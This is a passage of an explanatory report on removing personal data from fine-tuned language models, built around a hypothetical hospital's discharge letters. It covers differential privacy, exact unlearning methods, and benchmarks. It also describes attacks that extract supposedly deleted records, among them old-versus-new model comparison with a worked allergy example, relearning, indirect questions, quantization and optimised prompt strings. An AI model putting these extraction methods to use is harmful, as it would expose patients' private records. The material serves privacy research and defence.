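Supporters of large ε values can point to how much leakage falls in practice. Marek and colleagues attacked privately fine-tuned models with a strong membership test, which used a second model trained the same way on other records. On average, the test ranked a record used in training above an unused one 98–100% of the time without differential privacy and 73–78% of the time at ε = 8, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler test that needed only the base model did so 51–55% of the time at ε = 8. The strong test did better on text that resembled the pretraining data, so a base model pretrained on medical text may write better letters and also leak more about the letters used to fine-tune it.

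Mitchell and colleagues added far less noise, only 1/256 of the clipping limit. So little noise gives practically no formal guarantee. Even so, after about 1,350 training steps, it had reduced detection of most kinds of canary below the level the researchers considered worrying, where a test catches 75% of used canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of unused ones.

The same experiment is also the best reason not to rely on such results. When the researchers trained for longer to recover the lost quality, tests with all the older kinds of canary still suggested that the model was safe, but tests with their new canaries, which resemble odd but readable emails, showed that it wasn't. A client that had tested its model a year earlier, with only the older canaries, would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

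Modi and colleagues doubt that a worst-case limit of ε = 8 means much, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 3,000. Marek and colleagues conclude that sensitive data needs an ε below 0.1. Their evidence for this threshold is questionable, because their strong test still averaged 61–64% at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee should limit it to about 55%. Either the test's design inflated the scores, or the training was less private than stated. If the test's design inflated them, the figures for ε = 8 may also be too high.

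Large values of ε are still worth using instead of ordinary training, because they make known attacks much less effective. But at ε = 8 the client is relying on tests with the attacks researchers have tried so far, and a better attack could work on a model the client has already released. At ε = 1 or below, the mathematical guarantee also protects each record against future attacks, if the provider has implemented the method correctly.

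A contract that promises only "differentially private" training could allow almost any level of protection. It should state ε, δ, the unit of protection, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by removing a record or by replacing one. The same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

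## Can data be withdrawn by retraining without it?

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from Mrs Okafor's letter during training. If the hospital did not use it and she later objects, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without her letter.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set the standard that any shortcut has to meet. They compare all the models that each route could produce. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $F$ the forget set (the records that have to go) and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

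$$\Pr[U(A(D), F) \in S] = \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible models, where $D \setminus F$ means the dataset without the forget set. This resembles differential privacy with ε and δ both at zero, but it applies only after a request. Until then, the letter can influence the model as much as any other.

### Why fine-tuning makes retraining realistic

The hospital's base model was not trained on the letters, so the provider can go back to it and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the withdrawn data. For a small model, this can take less than an hour. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models. That is fair for pretraining, where removing one web page would mean repeating an enormous amount of computation.

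To retrain, the provider still needs the same base model and the other 49,999 letters. If it deleted the training file right after the job, the hospital has to upload the letters again. Once OpenAI stops accepting fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, its customers will only be able to delete the whole model, because they will no longer be able to retrain it there.

Retraining can also remove know-how. If a manufacturer withdraws all its maintenance records, the retrained model lacks whatever the old one learned only from them, including methods. But withdrawing a single letter doesn't remove facts that other letters repeat.

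### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The provider splits the letters into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a query, it runs all 20 models and combines their predictions. Mrs Okafor's letter has influenced only one model, so deleting it means retraining only that model, on about 2,500 letters.

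Each shard is divided into slices. Training adds one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint before each addition, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the letter was added. For a single request, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average.

Most of the savings disappear if many people ask at once. With $N$ letters, $S$ shards and $K$ randomly placed deletions handled together, the expected number of letters to retrain on is

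$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^K\right) - K$$

With 20 deletions and 20 shards, the deletions affect a fraction $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$ of the shards, or about 13, and the provider has to retrain on about 32,000 letters. With 60 deletions, about 19 shards are affected, so sharding avoids almost none of the retraining.

Putting all of one patient's letters in the same shard helps, because five letters scattered at random would affect between four and five shards on average.

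Splitting the data can also make the models less accurate. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining would, and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, the same design was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a trained model reduced the loss to about 4 points in a test with 10 shards and a different image collection. Fine-tuning also starts from a trained model, so it may lose less accuracy too.

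*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) describes SISA as impractical for language models because it needs too much computing and memory. LoRA removes much of the storage problem, but the provider still has to run the model 20 times to generate each token.

### Switching off layers instead of retraining

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) adapts SISA to LoRA so that the provider can delete data without retraining immediately. Its method, S3T, relies on the separate matrices that a LoRA adapter has for each layer of the model.

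Within a shard, the program first trains the adapter's top layer on slice 1 and freezes it. It then trains the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, the one below on slices 1 to 3, and so on. A letter in slice 3 can therefore affect only the third layer and those trained after it. To delete the letter, the provider switches those layers off and keeps using the rest. It should also erase the switched-off layers, because they still reflect the letter.

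If slice 1 is trained first, a letter in it affects every layer, so the provider trains several copies in advance with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. If a letter in slice 1 must be removed, the last copy loses only one layer because it was trained on that slice last.

S3T performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. On a general knowledge test, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6% with S3T and 43.3% without it. In an image experiment with 1,000 deletions, S3T was 25 times faster than retraining after every request and 2.8 times faster than SISA. However, the provider has to make and store the extra copies before anyone asks for a deletion. The model also loses everything it learned from the affected slice, so it gets worse with successive deletions until the provider retrains it from scratch.

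In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate copy of the base model for each contributor and add up the resulting weight changes. They can then remove a contributor by subtracting its change. To save space, they keep only the total and recreate a contributor's change when needed by retraining on its data with the same random choices, software and hardware. The change can't be recreated if the provider has already deleted the data, so a provider would have to subtract the change before deleting the data, or store every contributor's change separately.

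### Replaying a recorded run

A provider can also record the original training run in enough detail to repeat it. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) uses a program that logs which records went into each small batch, the random seed and the size of the training step. To delete some records, the program returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and reruns the training from there. It replaces each deleted record with a dummy text that has no effect on training, so all the other records keep their places and their random numbers.

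X used this method to remove 1,013 of 20,256 records from a training run on Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model. A reference run followed the same plan without those records. All 2,775,208,960 weights matched the reference bit for bit. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both. X used a single processor with fixed software and did not test training across several processors, which larger models usually need.

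The log took up only about 4 megabytes, but it has to be recorded during training, so replay can't help with a model trained without one.

Replay also saved little time, taking 52 minutes where the original run took 53. If $k$ deleted records are scattered at random through a single pass, the first comes on average about $1/(k+1)$ of the way through. Even with a checkpoint right before that record, the provider must repeat the rest of the run, which is about $k/(k+1)$ of it. The table compares this with SISA.

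| Deletions handled together | Repeated with SISA, 20 shards (no slices) | Repeated with replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 9 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

Replay has to repeat even more of the training when the run makes several passes over the data. With three passes, every letter appears in the first third of the run, so deleting even one means repeating about five-sixths of the run on average. For a short fine-tuning job with scattered deletions, the provider may as well start again from the base model. Replay saves more when the deleted records all came late in the run.

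### Which model counts as "trained without the data"?

Taking Mrs Okafor's letter out leaves a gap in its batch. The program can fill the gap with a dummy, train on a smaller batch, or move all the later letters up by one place. All three options use the same 49,999 letters, but they produced three different sets of weights in X's tests on a smaller Pythia model. Changing the batches changes which gradients the program adds together and can change the number of training steps.

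None of these is the only correct model trained without the letter. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition accepts any result that is as likely as it would have been without the letter, while X's definition requires one particular set of weights. A contract could use either definition, but it should name the base model, the remaining data and the training procedure.

A provider that promises only "unlearning" may be promising much less. *Position* (2026), a paper about the term, points out that researchers also use it for training that only changes what a model says in reply to certain prompts. A provider could suppress Mrs Okafor's diagnosis this way while leaving the letter's influence in the weights.

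Deletion is also hard to prove because there is no single correct answer. In *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), even models retrained without the deleted records failed a common membership test on one of two datasets.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining can help an attacker who kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a full dataset, then retrained from the base model without 10% of the data. Their attacker has the beginning of each deleted passage and can get token probabilities from both models.

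The attack looks for tokens that became less likely after the deletion. It gives each possible next token $x$ the score

$$\log q(x) = \log p_{\text{new}}(x) + w\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(x) - \log p_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

The formula starts from the new model's prediction and moves towards the old model's. If $w$ is greater than 1, it goes past the old model's prediction and exaggerates what the deleted data contributed. Wu and colleagues used $w = 2$ for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and 1.4 for Llama-2-7B.

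Suppose that after "Mrs Okafor is allergic to" the old model gives "aspirin" a probability of 0.4 and "penicillin" 0.3, while the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.03. The old model alone would answer "aspirin". With $w = 2$, $q$ is the old probability squared and divided by the new one, which is 0.32 for "aspirin" and 3 for "penicillin", so the attack picks "penicillin". The attack ignores tokens to which the old model gave an extremely low probability, since these would often produce nonsense.

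The table shows the percentage of deleted passages that the attacker recovered exactly. The news articles come from MUSE, a standard collection for testing unlearning. An AI model wrote the patient records for the experiment.

| Deleted data | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
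| Biology papers, Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Patient records | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

Deletion worked very well against an attacker who had only the new model. The few passages such an attacker recovered were presumably guesses, because the new model had never trained on them. An attacker with the old model could recover some passages, and could recover more with both models. Having both helped less when the models had trained for more epochs, because the attacker could then recover more from the old model alone.

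An attacker may also be able to compare the old model with the base model, as in the extraction attacks on fine-tuned models. But that comparison shows the effect of all 50,000 letters, whereas comparing the old model with the new one helps to single out the letters that somebody wanted removed.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. Adding up to ten times as much unrelated text to the retraining data reduced the recovery rate only slightly. Adding enough random noise to the training steps cancelled most of the attacker's gain but left the model barely better than the base model.

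#### Who can make the comparison

If the old model ran only on the provider's servers, the provider can replace it immediately. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that providers normally do this for legal reasons, which would leave an attacker with no old model to compare with the new one. But an attacker who had queried the old model about Mrs Okafor and saved the token probabilities could still compare those with the new model's. A doctor who had seen only the model's written replies could not carry out the published attack.

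Comparing the models before and after unlearning can also reveal who asked for deletion, and for a patient, the request itself may be sensitive. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this comparison identified deleted records better than ordinary membership inference on the original model.

Deleting some people's data may also expose the people whose data remains. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that deletion changed an image classifier's predictions less for pictures that remained in the training data than for pictures that had never been in it. An attacker with access to the model from before and after the deletion could use this difference to infer who else was in the data. The attacker could even be the person who requested the deletion and wanted to check that it had worked.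 The team did not test language models.

### What a full withdrawal has to reach

X points out that replay removes records from the file used for retraining, but not from backups, caches or old checkpoints. To withdraw Mrs Okafor's letter completely, the provider has to deal with several other things:

- Backups. These need to expire or be erased. Until they do, the provider needs a list of deleted letters, so that restoring a backup doesn't put hers into the next training run.
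- Old checkpoints. Every checkpoint made after the letter's first use has to go, along with the stored averages of past gradients. Earlier ones can stay.
- Merged models. The provider must add the new adapter to a clean copy of the base model and replace every merged copy of the old one.
- Synthetic data. The new model has to rewrite any text that the old model produced, and models trained on the old text need retraining.
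- Distilled models. These need retraining with the new model as their teacher.
- Training logs. X's log keeps the identifiers of deleted records, which could be patient numbers. X suggests replacing them with coded ones.

Each extra generation of models adds to the cost of the next deletion.

#### Does memorized text survive distillation?

The argument for leaving distilled models unchanged is that they reproduce little of their teacher's training data. In Borkar and colleagues' experiment, the teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages tested, the student 0.07%, and an ordinarily fine-tuned model of the student's size 0.17%. Nearly all of the 706 passages the student reproduced were easy to memorize, and both other models had memorized them too.

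The researchers then removed those 706 passages from the student's training data but kept the teacher that had trained on them. The new student reproduced only four passages, none of them among the original 706. This suggests that a student mostly memorizes text from its own training data and picks up little other text from its teacher's probabilities.

Training on a teacher's written output is riskier, because the output may contain text from the teacher's own training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes this point about companies that train on a competitor's model. If the hospital's old model wrote out part of Mrs Okafor's letter for a student model to learn from, removing the original letter from the training file would still leave that passage in the student's training data.

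Probabilities alone can sometimes also pass on memorized data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so the teachers could only memorize it. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for part of the data could then answer correctly for some of the rest, and in some cases all of it. Random data is very different from hospital letters, and the students needed enough of the teachers' probabilities. But the result shows that leaving records out of a student's training does not guarantee that the student contains no information about them.

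Even if a student reproduces none of a record, it may still reveal that the record was used. *Leaky Students* (2026) describes a membership test for students that practise on their own answers while a teacher with access to the reference answers corrects them. The student never copies the reference answers directly, but the test can still find signs of which records were used in training. A provider that has agreed to remove a letter's influence, and not just its wording, should therefore retrain the distilled models too.

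#### Released weights

Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. The provider can take down the file and ask users to delete their copies, and a licence may require them to. But the provider usually can't find every copy or confirm that users have deleted theirs. The same is true of adapters, merged models and distilled models that others have built from the release. Wu and colleagues note that users of open-weight models often save earlier versions for their own fine-tuning.

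Publishing a corrected version gives new users a model without the letter, but it also gives everyone who kept the old weights the second model they need for the comparison. The provider could block the published attack by offering the corrected model only through a chat window, without token probabilities. Anyone with the old weights could still extract whatever they could before.

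## Do cheaper unlearning methods remove the data?

Retraining takes Mrs Okafor's letter out of the model, but the provider has to repeat the fine-tuning and needs the other 49,999 letters to do it. Approximate unlearning takes less computation. It starts from the model that trained on the letter and adjusts the weights to make the model behave as if it hadn't. Many such methods stop the model from giving the deleted information when someone simply asks for it, but most do much worse when someone tries harder to extract it.

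### Training in reverse

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with one sign changed. Training lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Each step on the sentence about Mrs Okafor's allergy makes "penicillin" less probable.

The method has no built-in stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit. The loss on "penicillin" is 0.7 when the model gives the word a probability of 0.5, and 9.2 at 0.0001. The push on its score gets stronger as the word's probability $p$ falls. It is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is ten times stronger at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.9$. The method also suppresses the ordinary words that make up most of the letter, along with the diagnosis.

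Gradient ascent can severely damage a model's general abilities. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. The model's accuracy on a general multiple-choice exam fell from 61% to 24%, about what guessing among four options would give.

The usual remedy is to train on other data at the same time. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes the combined goal as

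$$\min_w \; L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ rewards the model for doing badly on the forget set, $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises it for doing badly on the retain set (the data that stays), and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and three co-authors proposed in 2024, replaces the unlimited forget loss with one that levels off. For a text $y$ in the forget set, the loss is

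$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the whole text under the current model, $p_{\text{old}}(y)$ is its probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a setting, often 0.1. As $p(y)$ approaches zero, so does the loss, so lowering $p(y)$ further barely reduces the loss.

Each NPO step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by

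$$\frac{2\,p(y)^{\beta}}{p(y)^{\beta} + p_{\text{old}}(y)^{\beta}}$$

This factor starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to 0.02 once the text has become $10^{20}$ times less probable, which for a 50-token passage means each token's probability has fallen by about 60%. In Wang and colleagues' test, NPO left the exam score at 44% instead of 24%, but it also removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

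Neither loss measures how a model that had never seen the letter would behave. Both only make the letter's text less probable.

### Methods that come with a guarantee

Guo and colleagues proposed certified removal in 2020. It requires the model after unlearning to be almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. *Position*, the paper on what "unlearning" should mean, gives a general form of this requirement. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ a model trained only on the retain set, then for every set $S$ of possible models

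$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Here ε and δ work as in differential privacy, and with both at zero the requirement becomes exact unlearning.

For a simple model, a provider can meet the requirement with one calculation. Suppose training found the weights $w$ that give the lowest possible loss. Removing one letter moves that lowest point slightly, to approximately

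$$w' = w + H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the deleted letter and $H$ is a matrix describing how the gradient on the remaining letters changes as the weights move. The result is slightly off, so the original training includes random noise to hide the error.

The guarantee assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training came close to it. These assumptions hold for simple classifiers such as logistic regression, but not for a language model. The matrix is also far too large to calculate in full, with about $2 \times 10^{15}$ entries for an adapter with 44 million weights. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that such methods generally fail at the scale of modern models.

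DP2Unlearning, Al Mahmud and colleagues' method, gets its guarantee from differential privacy instead. The provider trains a model on all the letters with differential privacy and saves a checkpoint. It then trains the checkpoint further on the same letters without differential privacy, and doctors use the resulting model. If Mrs Okafor objects, the provider returns to the saved checkpoint and repeats the second stage without her letter. Her letter can affect the new model only through the checkpoint, so the checkpoint's ε limits its influence. The team reports that this takes about half as much computation as full retraining.

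The provider has to set up DP2Unlearning before anyone asks for a deletion, and the method still needs the remaining letters. Until a request comes, the model in use has no privacy guarantee. For the hospital, repeating the fine-tuning from the original base model is simpler and removes the letter's influence completely. DP2Unlearning makes more sense when the first stage is long and expensive.

### Why the standard tests resemble the hospital's case

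Researchers need to know exactly what a model trained on to test unlearning properly. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on known data and then test whether some of it can be removed, so their results are directly relevant to fine-tuning contracts.

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. No model can have learned about these authors in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

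MUSE tests unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model can still reproduce the deleted text or answer questions about it, and whether membership inference can detect that the text was in the training data. It also checks whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the method still works on larger forget sets and after repeated deletion requests.

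The hospital has an easier task in one respect, because it knows which letters to remove. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song may not know which documents in its pretraining data contain the song. When they searched for such documents and used them as the forget set, unlearning did not selectively suppress the chosen songs and books.

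Both benchmarks include a reference model fine-tuned without the forget set to show how a model would answer if it had never seen the deleted data. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors. UUE is their method. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

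| Model | Overlap, deleted authors | Overlap, other authors | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.97 | 0.98 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.66 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.65 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| UUE | 0.48 | 0.89 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The retrained model scores 0.40 on authors it has never seen, presumably because answers repeat words from the question. A score of zero would therefore be a bad sign, as a model could get it by refusing every question without having forgotten anything. Gradient ascent and NPO stayed above 0.40, and they lost about a third of the overlap on authors they should have remembered.

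Forget quality is a stricter measure. For each question, TOFU compares the probabilities that a model gives to the correct answer and to several wrong ones. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned and retrained models' results could have come from the same distribution, and forget quality is the test's p-value. Every method failed by a wide margin. However, forget quality can show that the models differ but not by how much, and with 200 questions the test can detect small differences. When Wang and colleagues removed only 1% of the authors, which reduces the test to 40 questions, UUE scored 0.027.

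Scores also depend on how long and how aggressively researchers run each method. Earlier implementations often worked only in particular set-ups, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025) introduced a shared software framework for these benchmarks.

### How forgotten answers come back

#### Training on something else

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration by Hu, Fu and colleagues, who in 2024 made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, written by another AI model. The descriptions didn't contain the passage, but the model reproduced it afterwards.

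Yoon and colleagues suspected that training on similar sentence structures revives forgotten text more than training on a related subject does, though many researchers had concluded that the subject was responsible. They made a model unlearn ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark until it no longer gave their names. They then trained some copies on other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces, and other copies on questions in the same format that asked for different authors' names. They counted an answer as recovered only if it contained the exact full name.

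After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on facts about the same authors recovered nothing, but training on similarly worded questions about other people brought the names back after a few steps.

The likely explanation is that the answers all followed a template, such as "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is [name]", and unlearning had suppressed the template more than the name. Once the model relearned the template from answers about other authors, it could produce the name again.

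This is a risk for the hospital because discharge letters also follow templates. If the provider unlearned Mrs Okafor's letter and later updated the model with new patients' letters, the update could unintentionally restore what the model had learned from hers. The provider would have trouble screening for this because the new letters would look ordinary.

Rewording the forget set helped. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning, the names did not return in models given 50 unlearning steps. The average score on authors the model was meant to remember also rose, from 0.16 to 0.31.

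An attacker can't always recover unlearned data by training the model further. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment on Enron addresses, training on guessed addresses recovered almost nothing extra after deliberate unlearning.

#### Asking indirectly

A model that no longer answers "Who wrote *The Shining*?" may still answer "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods with questions like these. Before unlearning, they had Llama-3.1-8B list what it knew about each famous person and generated the questions from its answers. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

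| Steps of reasoning needed | Before unlearning | After unlearning (average) | Share still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.6 | 20.1 | 20% |
| Two | 97.2 | 27.0 | 28% |
| Three | 84.1 | 33.9 | 40% |

Using a different name for something in a two-step question raised accuracy by another 2.4 points. Shah and colleagues also found that the model computed answers to direct questions mostly in its middle layers, while for two-step questions it identified the book in the early layers and the author in later ones. They tentatively suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the middle layers, so the two-step process still works.

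These facts came from pretraining, where each one would have appeared many times. A detail from a single letter can probably be recovered in fewer ways. There was also no retrained model for comparison, so some correct answers may be guesses. But a medical record could still leak through an indirect question. If someone asked whether Mrs Okafor may take amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the answer could reveal her allergy even though the question didn't mention it.

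*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of indirect question. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent removed 72% of the correct answers to direct questions, but only 33% of the correct answers to questions the model could answer by elimination. Elimination questions are easier to guess, which may explain part of the gap. Asking the direct questions again with random sampling instead of greedy decoding recovered 42% of the answers that gradient ascent had suppressed.

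#### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with fewer digits. A 4-bit version allows only 16 different values within each group of weights.

Rounding a model's weights to compress it can undo unlearning, because unlearning changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0305. Both round to 0.03, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. This is especially likely with methods designed to preserve a model's abilities, because they keep the changes small.

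In Qian and colleagues' tests on three models, compression restored between 77.7% and 88.5% of the answers that gradient ascent and NPO had suppressed. Someone compressing a model can do this unintentionally, without a forget set or special prompts. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that 4-bit compression generally weakens unlearning more than 8-bit compression, which rounds less.

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, and none of them removed the knowledge thoroughly, resisted attacks and preserved the model's abilities all at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks recovered at most 12.9% of the suppressed answers after unlearning with PALU, but PALU halved the model's score on reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but left much of the knowledge in place.

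### Did the tests put the answers back?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these attacks teach the model the knowledge they are meant to uncover. In an earlier result they discuss, unlearning cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. This recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but only if the training could not have supplied it.

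To check this assumption on TOFU, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model that predates TOFU, on some of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess, so higher accuracy in a relearning test on TOFU can come from good guessing rather than recovered memory.

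Prompts can carry information too. One attack searches for a string of 100 tokens that makes a model answer forgotten questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 1,500 bits. Recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the answers could fit in the string, and the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained a model to memorize the biology questions, found a string that worked on it, and gave that string to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

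Results also varied with the test format. The same string nearly restored one model's accuracy when researchers looked at which answer letter the model preferred, but barely raised it when they compared the probabilities of the full answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests can make unlearning look either more or less effective than it is.

Their criticism weakens the multiple-choice results most and explains the others less well. Compression adds no information about the forget set. Questions about other authors might help a model guess a nationality, but would hardly let it produce an exact full name.

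A retrained model can settle many of these cases. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, puts the unlearned and retrained models through the same relearning and compares how much each one's unlearning score drops:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{drop for the retrained model}}{\text{drop for the unlearned model}},\; 1\right)$$

If the retrained model's score drops by 0.1 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, $R$ is 0.25, and most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the unlearned model. If both scores drop by 0.4, $R$ is 1, and the training taught both models the answers. A provider that fine-tunes a small model can feasibly make this comparison, but it could then use the retrained model instead of the unlearned one.

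### Methods built to withstand attack

Researchers have been designing unlearning methods to withstand further training since at least 2023, and several new ones appeared in 2026. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) began *RepSelect* by asking why further training reverses unlearning so easily. They broke the model's internal activity on the forget set into directions and ranked these by how much the activity varied along each. The top directions carried common words and broad subject matter, which ordinary text also uses. Older methods concentrated their changes in these directions. An attacker's fine-tuning did too, so it rewrote the same part of the model that unlearning had changed.

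RepSelect weakens the top directions in the gradient before changing the weights, so most of the change goes into directions specific to the forget set. Sondej and colleagues compared it with five older methods on three models and five datasets. They allowed every method the same disruption on ordinary text, then let an attacker train the model for ten passes on similar data. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered the probability of the unwanted answers at least four times as much as the best older method, and in one case 40 times as much.

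RepSelect also resisted prompts containing five or ten worked examples. An attacker who knew how it worked and targeted the same directions did worse than one using ordinary fine-tuning. General exam scores stayed within 1–2% of the original model's.

These relative gains are large, but some of the absolute gains are modest. On text about animal abuse, RepSelect left the probability of each token about 13% lower after the attack. Over a 50-token answer these reductions compound, leaving $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.1%, of the original probability. The probability of a single-word fact, such as a drug allergy, would fall by only about 13%.

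The datasets also differ from the hospital's because they cover things the models had already learned before the experiment: hazardous knowledge, facts about real people and bad habits such as flattery. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU and MUSE because unlearning may look more robust on facts recently added by fine-tuning. That is a good reason when the concern is pretraining data. The hospital's letters were recently added by fine-tuning, so RepSelect might work even better on them, but the experiment didn't test this.

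Other methods withstand some attacks and not others.

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for earlier methods. It also changes the less prominent directions, and most of those changes survived further training.
- *TULIP* (2026) held up against reworded TOFU questions and 8-bit compression, but weakened under 4-bit compression.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word recall of MUSE texts low after 4-bit compression, at 5.79 out of 100 for news and 0.87 for books. The score for answering questions about the deleted news still rose by 9.43 points, to 28.80.

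A contract should not treat any of these as proof that the data has been removed. They show that certain attacks failed on the models tested, and none puts a bound on what a new attack could recover.

### Does hiding an answer count as removing the data?

The disagreement over these results is partly about what unlearning is for. *Position* would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the data, so training a model to refuse questions about Mrs Okafor would not count, however reliably it refuses. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, where the model stops producing the information under normal use but may still contain it. The highest level, where even someone with the weights can't recover the information, is still an open problem for large models.

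*Position* also considers the opposing view that it is enough for a model not to reveal the data. In many products, the danger is that a user will see private data, and a model that never reveals it prevents that. The paper accepts this as a worthwhile goal but argues that it should have a different name, because "unlearning" suggests a stronger guarantee.

This distinction matters when data teaches a model a skill. *Position* describes a hypothetical company that trained a model on mathematical solutions copied without permission. The model could refuse every question from the copied set and still be better at mathematics from having trained on it. Similarly, if a manufacturer withdraws its maintenance records and the provider only suppresses their wording, the model may still use what it learned from them to predict failures, and the provider would continue to benefit.

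Removing a patient's letter doesn't guarantee that the model will stop generating claims about her health, either. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues made this point in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025). If a relative's letter also mentions Mrs Okafor's allergy, a model retrained without her own letter may still reveal it. The retrained model may also make up an answer, such as an allergy to aspirin. In both cases, the provider would have removed her letter perfectly. A patient who wants the model never to discuss her health needs the provider to suppress outputs about it as well as remove her data.

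#### When suppression is enough

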